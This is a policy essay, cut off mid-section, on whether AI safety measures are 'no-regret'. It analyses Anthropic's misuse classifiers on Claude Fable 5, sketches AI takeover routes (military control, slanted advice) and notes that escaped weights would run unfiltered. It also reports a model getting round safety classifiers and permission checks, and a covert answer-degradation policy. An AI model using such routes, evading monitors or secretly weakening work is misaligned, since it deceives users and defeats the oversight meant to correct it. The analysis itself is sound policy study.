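# Whether Any AI Safety Defence Is No-Regret Once Its Costs Are Counted

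## What the no-regret label claims and what has to be counted

A no-regret measure is a precaution that its supporters recommend however the future turns out. Economists and governments have argued since at least the 1990s about no-regret climate measures, such as emission cuts that would pay for themselves. People who work on AI policy now make similar claims for defences against dangerous AI, including research on how AI systems work, disclosure rules, better-guarded data centres and preparations for a pandemic. The idea is appealing because experts disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether it would ever act against the people who built it. If a precaution is worth taking on all of these views, people can adopt it without settling the disagreement first.

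The worst outcome these defences address is takeover, in which an AI system gains power over people that they cannot take back. In a *persuasion-led takeover*, the AI gains power mainly by persuading, manipulating or deceiving people. In a *hard-power takeover*, it does so mainly through cyberattack, weapons, machines or control of physical resources. It is possible that neither will ever happen. A defence that works well in one of these futures can be useless in another, and it has costs in all of them. Whether any defence is no-regret therefore depends on what "regret" means and which costs are counted.

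### Regret and the readings of "no-regret"

Decision theorists measure regret by comparing a choice with the best choice available in the same scenario. Write u(a, s) for how well action a turns out in scenario s, after all its costs. The regret of a in s is then

r(a, s) = (max over b of u(b, s)) − u(a, s)

where b runs over every action open to the decision-maker, doing nothing included. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when no alternative would have done better.

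People who call a measure no-regret may mean different things. Some mean that it is *worth doing anyway* because its side benefits exceed its full cost, even without counting any reduction in the danger it targets. Others mean that it is *never worse than nothing* because it does at least as well as taking no measure in every scenario considered. Taken literally, the term means *zero regret*, which requires that no other use of the same resources would have done better in any scenario. The more modest term *low-regret* describes a measure whose worst-case regret is small but not zero.

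An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a government has the budget for one of three measures. Measure A works against persuasion, B works against force, and C works a little against both. The numbers are gains over doing nothing, in arbitrary units, with the regret in brackets.

| Choice | Persuasion-led takeover | Hard-power takeover | Neither | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
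| A | 6 (0) | 0 (8) | −1 (1) | 8 |
| B | 0 (6) | 8 (0) | −1 (1) | 6 |
| C | 3 (3) | 3 (5) | 0 (0) | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 (6) | 0 (8) | 0 (0) | 8 |

C is never worse than doing nothing, and it has the smallest worst-case regret, but that regret is not zero. If the AI turns to force, a government that chose C gets 3, when it would have got 8 with B. A zero-regret measure would have to score at least 6, 8 and 0 across the three futures, matching the best option in each, and no measure on the list comes close. C is also not quite worth doing anyway, because in the calm future its side benefits only just cover its cost.

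Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. A measure that scored −4, 2 and 1 would be worth doing anyway, because it has a net benefit in the calm future, but it would make a persuasion-led takeover worse. There are real examples of such measures in the history of flood defences.

Worst-case regret also leaves out how likely each scenario is. If each kind of takeover has a 10 percent chance, the expected gains are −0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.6 for C. If the chance of a hard-power takeover rises to 50 percent and persuasion stays at 10, the expected gain is 3.6 for B and 1.8 for C. Someone confident about how an AI would take power therefore has good reason to pass over C, the all-rounder.

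An odder weakness is that a low-regret verdict depends on which alternatives are compared. Suppose the government discovers a drastic fourth option, D, that scores 0, 12 and −10. D is a poor choice by this standard, with a worst-case regret of 10. But adding it raises the best possible score under a hard-power takeover from 8 to 12, which raises C's worst-case regret to 9 and leaves B's at 6. B now looks safest, even though B and C have not changed.

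### What happened to the label in climate policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its 2001 *No Regrets Options* defined such options as cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions with negative net costs, because their direct or indirect benefits are large enough to offset the expense. By convention, those benefits exclude avoided climate damage. This is the "worth doing anyway" reading of the label. A new boiler qualifies if it saves enough on fuel to cover its price, even if the climate would not have changed.

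Whether no-regrets options can exist depends on where an economy starts. The IPCC drew a curve, the production frontier, that shows the largest emission cut an economy can make at each level of output. An economy on the curve can cut emissions further only by giving up output. An economy below it is wasting something, and can increase both its emission cuts and its output. Anyone who claims that an option is no-regrets is therefore also claiming that such waste exists and that someone knows how to remove it cheaply.

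In principle the sum includes every cost, from side effects on third parties to the expense of implementing a policy. The IPCC admitted in 2001 that most studies had left some of these out, and did so again in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). In 2001 it also mentioned a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must not turn out to have prevented an even better outcome, for instance by locking a country into something it cannot reverse. This definition comes much closer to zero regret, but the IPCC observed that writers on emission cuts had not adopted it.

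The omitted costs matter a great deal. Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) compared two ways of estimating what it would cost to cut emissions by 2030. The IPCC works from the bottom up, adding up 43 activities such as wind farms, efficient buildings and electric cars. Three leading economic models work from the top down and treat cost as a function of the total cut. At up to $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the IPCC's method yields a cut of 43 percent and the models average 26 percent. Most of the gap comes from cuts that cost nothing or save money. The IPCC's total includes such cuts, equal to 16 percent of emissions, while the models include none because the economists who build them assume that anything profitable would already have happened. Without these cuts, the two methods differ by less than 2 percentage points at costs between $20 and $50 per tonne.

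Kotchen and his co-authors agree only partly with the economists. They point out that the IPCC's sum covers only money. An electric car may be cheaper over its lifetime, but a buyer who prefers the familiar kind loses something by switching, and the sum omits that loss. Still, people, firms and governments do make inefficient decisions, so some of the free gains must be real. Kotchen and his co-authors find it plausible that the bottom-up costs need revising upward and the top-down costs downward.

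*Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) shows how far off projections can be. It reports a field trial of a US program that insulates the homes of low-income families and replaces their furnaces. The program pays only for work that passes a cost-benefit test based on engineers' projections. The researchers randomly chose roughly a quarter of about 30,000 Michigan households, then encouraged and helped them to apply. Homes that took part used 10 to 20 percent less energy a month, but the work cost about twice what it saved, and the savings were only some 30 percent of those projected. The researchers also checked whether families had turned up the heat once it became cheaper, and found no significant rise in indoor temperatures. Even with the benefit of lower emissions included, the return to society was −7.8 percent a year.

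In the same trial, few households took up the work, even though it was free to them. The researchers' campaign of almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls raised participation from under 1 percent to about 6 percent. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that many of the repairs were not profitable. For three decades, economists had usually blamed ignorance, inattention or lack of credit when people neglected home repairs that they believed were profitable. The trial's result is an average for one program in one state, so it does not settle whether efficient lighting or better factory motors are profitable.

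A measure can also fail by adding to the danger. *The dynamics of vulnerability*, by Dilling, Daly and colleagues, argues that helping people adapt to today's weather may not prepare them for the future climate. According to *Adaptation Policy* (2015), a summary in Nature Climate Change of that review of more than 150 publications, flood defences drew more people onto flood plains, where they had more to lose if the defences broke. In Ghana, workers whose farming and fishing were at risk from climate change also took up charcoal-making, which degraded the forests and left their communities more exposed in the long run. The review defines a no-regrets policy as one that people consider worthwhile in its own right, whatever the climate does. Flood defences could meet that definition and still, if they failed, leave a town worse off than if it had never built them.

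No-regrets options are still possible. The IPCC replied to the sceptics that they exist where markets or institutions fail because people lack information, prices are misleading, or nobody has clear rights over a resource. It argued that such a failure is necessary but not sufficient. Somebody also has to find a policy that corrects the failure for less than the correction is worth, and then decide to adopt it.

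The 2007 assessment added two more sources of free gains. One is side benefits such as cleaner air. The other is revenue, because a government can tax carbon and use the money to reduce other taxes that do economic harm. Critics of the revenue argument replied that if the harmful taxes should be cut anyway, cutting them is not a benefit of the carbon policy. Their point also applies outside climate policy, since a side benefit counts in a measure's favour only if the measure brings it about.

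The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Rapid ‘low regrets’ decision making for net zero policy* later made the weaker label stricter. It starts from the UK government's definition, actions that are cost-effective now and will stay beneficial, and adds four essential criteria. The decision must play a major part in cutting emissions, avoid lock-in to high-carbon technology, lower future costs and make the best use of any scarce resource. Hydrogen, for example, should go first to industrial processes that have few other low-carbon choices. The IPCC's definition depends entirely on side benefits, but here they are only desirable. The Academy also warns that low-regrets decisions alone will not get the country to net zero, and that the bigger and riskier decisions still have to be made.

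### If it pays anyway, why has nobody done it?

The climate record suggests asking this question of any measure that supposedly pays for itself, and only some of the possible answers support the no-regret label. Maybe somebody is already doing it, in which case recommending it adds little. Maybe it costs more than estimated, as with the Michigan insulation. Maybe a market or an institution is failing, in which case a supporter should be able to name the failure and explain how the measure corrects it at a reasonable cost. Or the opportunity may be new, which would be a weak explanation for loft insulation but is often a fair one for AI, where a problem can be a few months old.

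A market failure helps show that a safety measure is worth doing anyway only if it affects the measure's side benefits, because that reading of the no-regret label gives no credit for averting a catastrophe. For instance, if customers cannot tell a reliable AI product from an unreliable one, developers will underinvest in reliability, and a testing scheme that reveals the difference could pay for itself even if no AI were dangerous. A more popular argument is that an AI company spends too little on preventing a catastrophe because it would not bear the full cost of one it caused. This may well be true, and it may be an excellent reason to act, but it does not support the label, because the only benefit it identifies is the averted catastrophe.

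### Who makes the claim for AI measures

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, supports robust safety measures even though he doubts the danger that motivates many of their other advocates. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that an AI was unlikely to go rogue, and he opposes most proposals for regulating the technology. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at around 10 percent. He listed some measures that he thought would lower it, including research on the inner workings of models, work on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend), transparency rules for companies, and AI monitors that watch other AIs. Ball agreed that all of them would help in a wide variety of circumstances. He added others, such as checks on who is buying large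 amounts of computing power and technical ways of identifying whom a software agent belongs to, and said these would be useful even if AI never amounts to more than very good chatbots. Wiblin later summed up Ball's position, fairly, as a preference for robust interventions "we're unlikely to regret".

Ball limits the idea in two ways. He worries that early regulation will lock society into a bad arrangement, a harm that the IPCC's broader definition was meant to include. He also expects that society will eventually have to choose between more safety and more speed. He thinks the easy gains exist because AI risk management is still so primitive. In the IPCC's terms, the field is well below its frontier, so safety can still improve before further gains require giving something up.

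Ball also answers the objection that nobody has done these things by saying that businesses are doing them to some extent. A large regulated company that wants to use AI agents needs systems that outsiders cannot easily trick, and it will pay for them. He expects governments to do very little of this work themselves, and lawsuits and insurance to supply much of the incentive. He grants that markets, insurance and liability may not be enough for very unlikely catastrophes, but the case for doing more then depends on the risk of catastrophe again.

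Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation that produces the podcast, is on the more worried side. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, he looks for interventions that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many perspectives. This test is close to "never worse than nothing", but it judges interventions across people's opinions rather than across scenarios. His eleven priorities include faster alignment research, independent testing, tighter security at AI companies, standby powers such as an off-switch and a prepared slowdown, and pandemic defences that would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections. Among the candidates, he prefers those that are most neglected relative to their upside. An economist might see that neglect as a warning, since work that nobody does may have a hidden drawback. Todd concedes that every intervention has drawbacks and could easily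 make things worse.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) uses the more modest label "low-regret" in its subtitle, and offers 23 such recommendations for a period in which AI does more and more of the research that produces the next AI. The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where they work, published the criteria with the recommendations. A recommendation should target serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, have an upside even if the risk proves unlikely, avoid handicapping cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that others are likely to misuse. The third criterion requires an upside in the paper's summary, but in the fuller version either clear benefits or low costs are enough. A measure with low costs and no side benefits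 would meet the fuller version and still lose a little in a calm future, as A and B do in the table. None of the five criteria directly covers false confidence, or the better work that the same people might have done.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made a more formal attempt in Europe. For its *AI Preparedness*, evaluators judged more than forty policy options against five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. Twenty options survived. The centre flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a significant downside in a particular scenario, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the option never does worse than nothing. The centre also warns against picking options individually, since some depend on others. A proposed European research institution, for example, needs the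 computing power that another option would supply. An option's good rating therefore depends in part on whether others are carried out. The five futures also differ in the pace of progress and in who controls it, so the ratings are little evidence of whether an option would withstand persuasion or force.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the boldest no-regret claim, which is that some proposals would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. None of these writers shows that their favoured measures have zero regret. That would require comparing each measure with the best rival use of the same money and people in every scenario, and Todd's ranking by neglect is only a step in that direction.

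### How an AI might take power

Wiblin described to Ball a hard-power takeover, the kind that is easier to picture. Armed forces hand most of their decisions to AI because rivals who do so can act faster than any human commander. If one unified system ends up controlling most of a military, it could stage a coup, and nobody would have the means to remove it. Ball replied that, in his experience in government, armed forces struggle to use AI at all. Weapons from different makers do not communicate, and he thought connecting everything would take 15 to 20 years, or more. He expects AI to gain control over physical systems in general slowly.

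Ball also doubts that force would be an intelligent machine's best route to power. He argues that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses, and that an AI that wanted power and security would do better to create enormous economic value than to fight. People would then give the power away themselves, as in a persuasion-led takeover, but it would count as that kind of takeover only if the AI manipulated or deceived them. For example, a trusted AI adviser used by thousands of officials and executives could slant its advice year after year so that budgets, contracts and access to sensitive systems came under its control, with people approving every step. An AI that earned its position by honest trade would fit neither the force scenario nor the persuasion one, though the outcome might still trouble people who had expected to stay in charge.

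The two routes can mix. An AI might deceive an engineer to seize a data centre, or break into an email account to blackmail a minister. The accounting depends on where most of the AI's power comes from, because a defence against one route is usually weak against the other. Stronger server security does little against an AI whose users willingly carry out its suggestions, and labelling machine-written text is of little use once an AI has taken the server.

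### The costs that belong in the sum

The *usefulness cost* is the legitimate work that a measure blocks, slows or makes worse. For example, *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a catalogue of governance proposals, warns that requiring AI developers to hold government licences could limit the spread of beneficial uses of AI, including some that would help society cope with AI's harms. This cost applies in every scenario, including the calm one, so it matters a great deal to any claim that a measure is worth doing anyway.

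A *competitiveness cost* is the ground a developer or country loses to rivals by taking a safety measure. A company that holds back a finished model for an extra month of tests gives its competitors a month to win over its customers. The public may lose nothing if the competitors are equally careful, but if they are careless, the measure has moved business towards a more dangerous product. It then makes outcomes worse in the takeover scenarios, as well as losing the company money.

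*Relocation* means that use or development moves to a model, company or country where the measure does not apply. If a guarded service refuses someone's request, they can turn to an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, run and modify. Relocation reduces a measure's benefits but not its drawbacks. Honest users who find the guarded service tiresome may leave too, and its developer can then no longer see what they do.

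The flood plains are a case of *false security*, in which people trust a measure more than its protection warrants and so take more risk. *The AI regulator's toolbox* suggests that licences could have the same effect. Regulators might grow overconfident about the firms they had approved, and a firm might use its licensed status to sell harmful products that the licence does not cover, as has happened in financial services. Of the five costs, false security is the most likely to make a measure worse than nothing, and it does so in the scenarios where protection matters most. It is also hard to measure in advance, because the overconfidence shows only when something fails.

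The last thing to count is *displaced effort*, the money, staff or political attention that a measure takes from work that might do more good. An engineer who spends the year filling in compliance forms is not doing alignment research that year. Todd estimates that thousands of people work full-time on his priorities, while more than 100,000 work to bring more advanced AI sooner, so a few hundred specialists on the wrong task would be a serious loss. In the table, the better work that C displaces is already listed as A and B, so the loss is included in C's regret. Subtracting it from C's own score as well would count it twice. When the displaced work is not among the listed options, its value has to be subtracted from the measure's score, or it won't be counted at all.

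## Misuse filters on Claude Fable 5

Misuse filters are a good place to start counting costs because they work on live traffic and their operator can log everything they block. The best-documented ones belong to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In January 2026 its researchers described a filter that needed about 1 percent more computing and refused one request in 2,000. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with filters that blocked almost every question about biology. The two sets of filters work in much the same way and differ mainly in the rules Anthropic gave them.

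### Scores and thresholds

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what Claude may help with, which allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not making chemical weapons. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial conversations and trains the classifier on them. The classifier then scores how likely each real conversation is to break the rules, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold.

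With a lower threshold, the filter misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more honest ones. A simple sum shows where the threshold should go. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, H the harm from answering a dangerous request, and B the loss from blocking an honest one. Blocking is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B / (B + H)

If allowing a dangerous request does 9,999 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Almost everyone it blocks near that threshold will be innocent.

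Anthropic uses a fallback that hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This reduces B, because the user still gets an answer, and so justifies more blocking. A more capable main model raises H, because it could do more damage if misused, but it also raises B, because honest users lose more when they can't use it.

Moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a more accurate classifier.

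### The cheap filter

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the share of harmless requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation needed for screening by doing it in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that Claude already produces internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe checks every exchange (a request together with its answer) and sends about 5.5 percent of them to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. A false alarm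 from the probe only sends the exchange to the classifier, so the probe can be set to flag exchanges on weak evidence.

The researchers trialled this system alongside normal service on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in the test.

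Anthropic's post describes the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop. The arithmetic is right, but the 0.38 percent comes from the company's 2025 research on the original system. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, which refused far fewer requests than the original.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals per million production queries |
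|---|---|---|
| Older design, as rebuilt | 100 | 730 |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 380 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 360 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 500 |

Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt version. The researchers had set the rebuilt version's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so part of the headline drop may come from that choice or from a change in the traffic. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it, although it is far cheaper and withstood the testers better.

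The computing figures are easier to reconcile. The paper's "40x" reduction is relative to the compute-heavy single classifier in the second row. The reduction relative to the older design is about 29-fold. That leaves 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent, or about 0.8 percent, which is close to the 1 percent in the company's post.

On these numbers, a narrow filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons makes the model only very slightly less useful. It is harder to judge how much other work the filter displaced. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and some of them might otherwise have worked on alignment, though several worked on infrastructure or ran the testing.

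### Fable 5's wider line

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. The company said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

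Fable 5's 5 percent fallback rate can't be compared directly with the earlier refusal rates of 0.38 and 0.05 percent, because it counts sessions and they count exchanges. A session can contain many exchanges, and a single fallback is enough to count it. If every exchange had an independent 0.05 percent chance of being flagged, a session of 100 exchanges would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one flag. The 100-fold gap between Fable 5's rate and the January system's 0.05 percent therefore doesn't show that Fable 5's filter is 100 times as intrusive. Real flags are not independent, since a virologist may trigger the filter repeatedly while an accountant may never do so. Converting one rate into the other would require knowing how long sessions are and how the flags cluster. A fallback also leaves the user with an answer, which a refusal does not.

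Independent tests give a better picture of what users lost. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected the results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index and about 35 percent of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that AI agents do on their own. Another firm, Vals AI, scored the model once with Opus 4.8's answers included and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and the model's rank on that set from second to 94th.

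Most people therefore lost almost none of the model's usefulness, while a few lost almost all of it. A company can spread computing costs over all its customers through slightly higher prices, and an extra 1 percent is a minor expense for each of them. It can't spread the loss to a biologist whose every question goes to Opus 4.8, and who has in effect not received Fable 5 at all. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter has the same two-stage design as the January system, so low-cost screening was already available. The loss of usefulness came from the range of subjects the filter covered.

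### The complaints

Security researchers immediately noticed how much the filter blocked. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research for IBM's X-Force security team, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported that Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, had set off the filter by asking the model to "write secure code". Secure code helps keep attackers out, so in such cases the filter obstructed defence against the attacks it was meant to stop.

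In a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist fears that if regulators made Fable 5's launch filters a standard, people would be unable to ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The biologist also argues that Anthropic has not shown with data that current models make mass murder easier than other technologies do, and that Chinese models would supply the same abilities in under a year anyway.

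Anthropic's own tests found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a would-be weapon maker significant help. The biologist's main scientific argument is that intelligence alone cannot speed up biology very much, because researchers still have to wait for slow experiments on living things. This weakens the case for the filter less than it seems to. If experiments are the bottleneck, a clever model is less useful to both terrorists and drug developers, so blocking it sacrifices less benefit. In the earlier sum, H and B both shrink, and the best threshold may hardly change.

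The angriest reaction was to a restriction that affected very few requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on a paragraph in the model's 319-page safety document. When Fable 5 detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it would deliberately weaken its answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

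Dean Ball, who favours robust safety measures, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the case that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use the model for its own research while holding others back. Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the limits visible and openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

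*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible filter for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. The hidden filter was therefore better by the measures used so far, but a count of refusals leaves out two harms. A user who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor can't look for a better one elsewhere, and everyone else has to wonder about their own answers.

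### Compared with what?

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose a broad, crude filter because waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The crude filter let people outside biology use the model immediately.

This is a reasonable defence if the alternative was to delay. A biologist who got Opus 4.8's answer in June was roughly as well off as if Fable 5 had not been released, and everyone else was better off. The comparison isn't perfect, because programmers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got an outright refusal unless they had switched on the fallback, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions sessions that stopped in the middle of a task. Still, users were little worse off than they would have been under a delay.

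They lost a great deal compared with an unfiltered release. If nobody would have misused Fable 5, the wide filter did worse than no filter, so it fails the "never worse than nothing" test on that comparison. The result depends on whether "nothing" means no filter or no release.

The decision to release also raises the problem of false security. In April, Anthropic gave its first model of this class only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because it considered general release too dangerous without stronger safeguards. By June it judged the safeguards strong enough. The filter therefore reduced the danger from each user but greatly increased the number of users, much as flood defences draw people onto a flood plain. If the filter fails badly, the world could be worse off than if Anthropic had never built it and had kept the model restricted.

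There were early signs that it might not stop every attacker. Anthropic's public contest found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", which slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop the most determined. Anthropic also says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch in time.

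To catch them, it keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, which is a further drawback of the filter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. The same rule could create legal problems for a bank or a hospital.

### The line moves back

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter cybersecurity filter after a government suspension, it acknowledged that the filters block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. It calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin. On August 7 it reduced the margin for biology. Staff rewrote the constitution to spell out which harmless uses are exempt, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks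 to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, then about 85 percent of the biology fallbacks at launch were adding almost no protection. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), though "generally" leaves room for some misses. Still, the result suggests that most of the lost usefulness came from releasing early, and that a few weeks of work on the rules could restore it.

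The rest will be harder to remove. Growing a dangerous virus can be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon, and a classifier often can't distinguish the two from the conversation alone. Anthropic therefore has programmes that vet scientists and give those it approves a version with looser filters. This helps scientists at established laboratories, but probably does less for a student or a small company that struggles to get approved.

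Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which replaced Fable 5 on September 1, describes a similar change in cybersecurity. The filter now lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which is mostly defenders' work. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. False alarms are less frequent than they were with Fable 5 at launch but more frequent than with the less capable Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model that is better at hacking.

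Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that biology and medical questions would trigger 85 percent fewer. The 85 percent reduction is probably the August improvement rather than a new one, because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

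Axios also found a hint of relocation. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He is only one source, and his business is helping users switch between models, but his remark is consistent with Anthropic's decision to loosen its filters twice in a month, which it would have had less reason to do if it were losing no users. Relocation also limits how long the protection lasts. Around the time of the launch, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to 12 months.

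### Who pays, and in which language

The cost of a safeguard may depend on the user's language as well as his or her profession. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, studied safety training, in which a developer adjusts the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. They compared four open-weight models with altered copies that had lost the tendency to refuse. Both versions answered 300 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer program, in English and five other languages. An AI judge then chose the more helpful answer. For each language L, the researchers defined

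Cost(L) = the probability that the judge prefers the altered copy

Extra cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the extra loss of helpfulness compared with English was 19.3 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 and 10.9 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It was only 0.6 for Meta's Llama 3.3 and −10.3 for Qwen3, a newer Alibaba model. Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages consistently lose more helpfulness, but the results for only two of their four models clearly support this. They attribute the Qwen3 result to its safety training having less effect outside English, which gives those users more helpful answers but weaker protection.

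Part of the gap comes from answer length. Among answers of similar length, it shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. A cost of 50 percent would mean the judge had no overall preference. Gemma 3's cost was about 18 percent in English and 37 percent in the other languages, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version in both cases, but by a smaller margin outside English.

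Refusals explain only some of the difference. On two of the three sets of requests, the safety-trained models refused only a little more often than the copies, and the gap came mostly from answers that were less detailed or practical. A developer who counted only refusals would have missed it. The study did not cover classifiers outside a model, so its figures can't be applied to Fable 5. An average fallback rate could still hide a gap between languages, just as it hides what happened to the biologists.

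An older concern is that safety training makes a model worse at everything. Researchers call a loss of reasoning ability from this training the "safety tax", which has its own section in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Yoon and colleagues found no such loss on ordinary tests in ten languages. The safety-trained versions scored slightly higher than the copies with their refusals removed in all four cases, from 68.9 against 68.5 for Llama 3.3 to 66.0 against 62.2 for Gemma 3. But removing the refusals may have damaged the copies, which would hide a real loss from safety training.

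Separate classifiers largely avoid the problem because they leave the main model unchanged. Anthropic says that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Claude Mythos 5, the version with some filters lifted. A classifier reduces usefulness only where it flags something, so a developer can loosen it in weeks without retraining the main model.

### If the model is the danger

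Anthropic says these safeguards target misuse by bad actors, and it assesses the danger from the model's own behaviour separately. For someone whose main worry is an AI takeover, stopping human misuse is therefore a side benefit. A narrow filter with 1 percent extra computing and 500 refusals per million could well be worth having for that benefit alone, if it stops even a few serious crimes. The argument is much weaker for the filter Fable 5 had in June.

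The filter would do almost nothing to stop a takeover that relied mainly on persuasion. An AI adviser that slants its recommendations to officials writes no malicious code and describes no pathogens. Each memo might look defensible by itself, with the slant visible only across thousands of them, but the classifier scores one conversation at a time. It is also unclear how persuasive these models are. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual refusals could run influence campaigns. The model scored in the range the company associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

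The filter would be more useful in a hard-power takeover. A classifier screens the exchange regardless of who wanted the attack, so if a model began to break into a server during a customer's session, the filter might stop it as it would a human hacker's request. It would also obstruct a hostile outside AI that tried to use Fable 5 as a tool.

This protection works only where the filter is running. The classifier is separate from the model weights, so a copy that escaped from Anthropic's servers would run without most of its restrictions. Vetted users already work with looser filters. The model can also undermine its own supervision. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model had worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 100 of every million outputs monitored. In these cases, the model was trying to finish a user's task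 and showed no sign of pursuing a goal of its own. A power-seeking model would have a much stronger reason to look for the same gaps.

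## The June 2026 recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using it. In response, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters, which Anthropic had given only to a small group of cyber defenders. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a stricter filter. Relocation matters much more here than it did for Fable 5's everyday fallbacks, because a recall removes the whole model and leaves every user to find a substitute.

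### The order and the reasons for it

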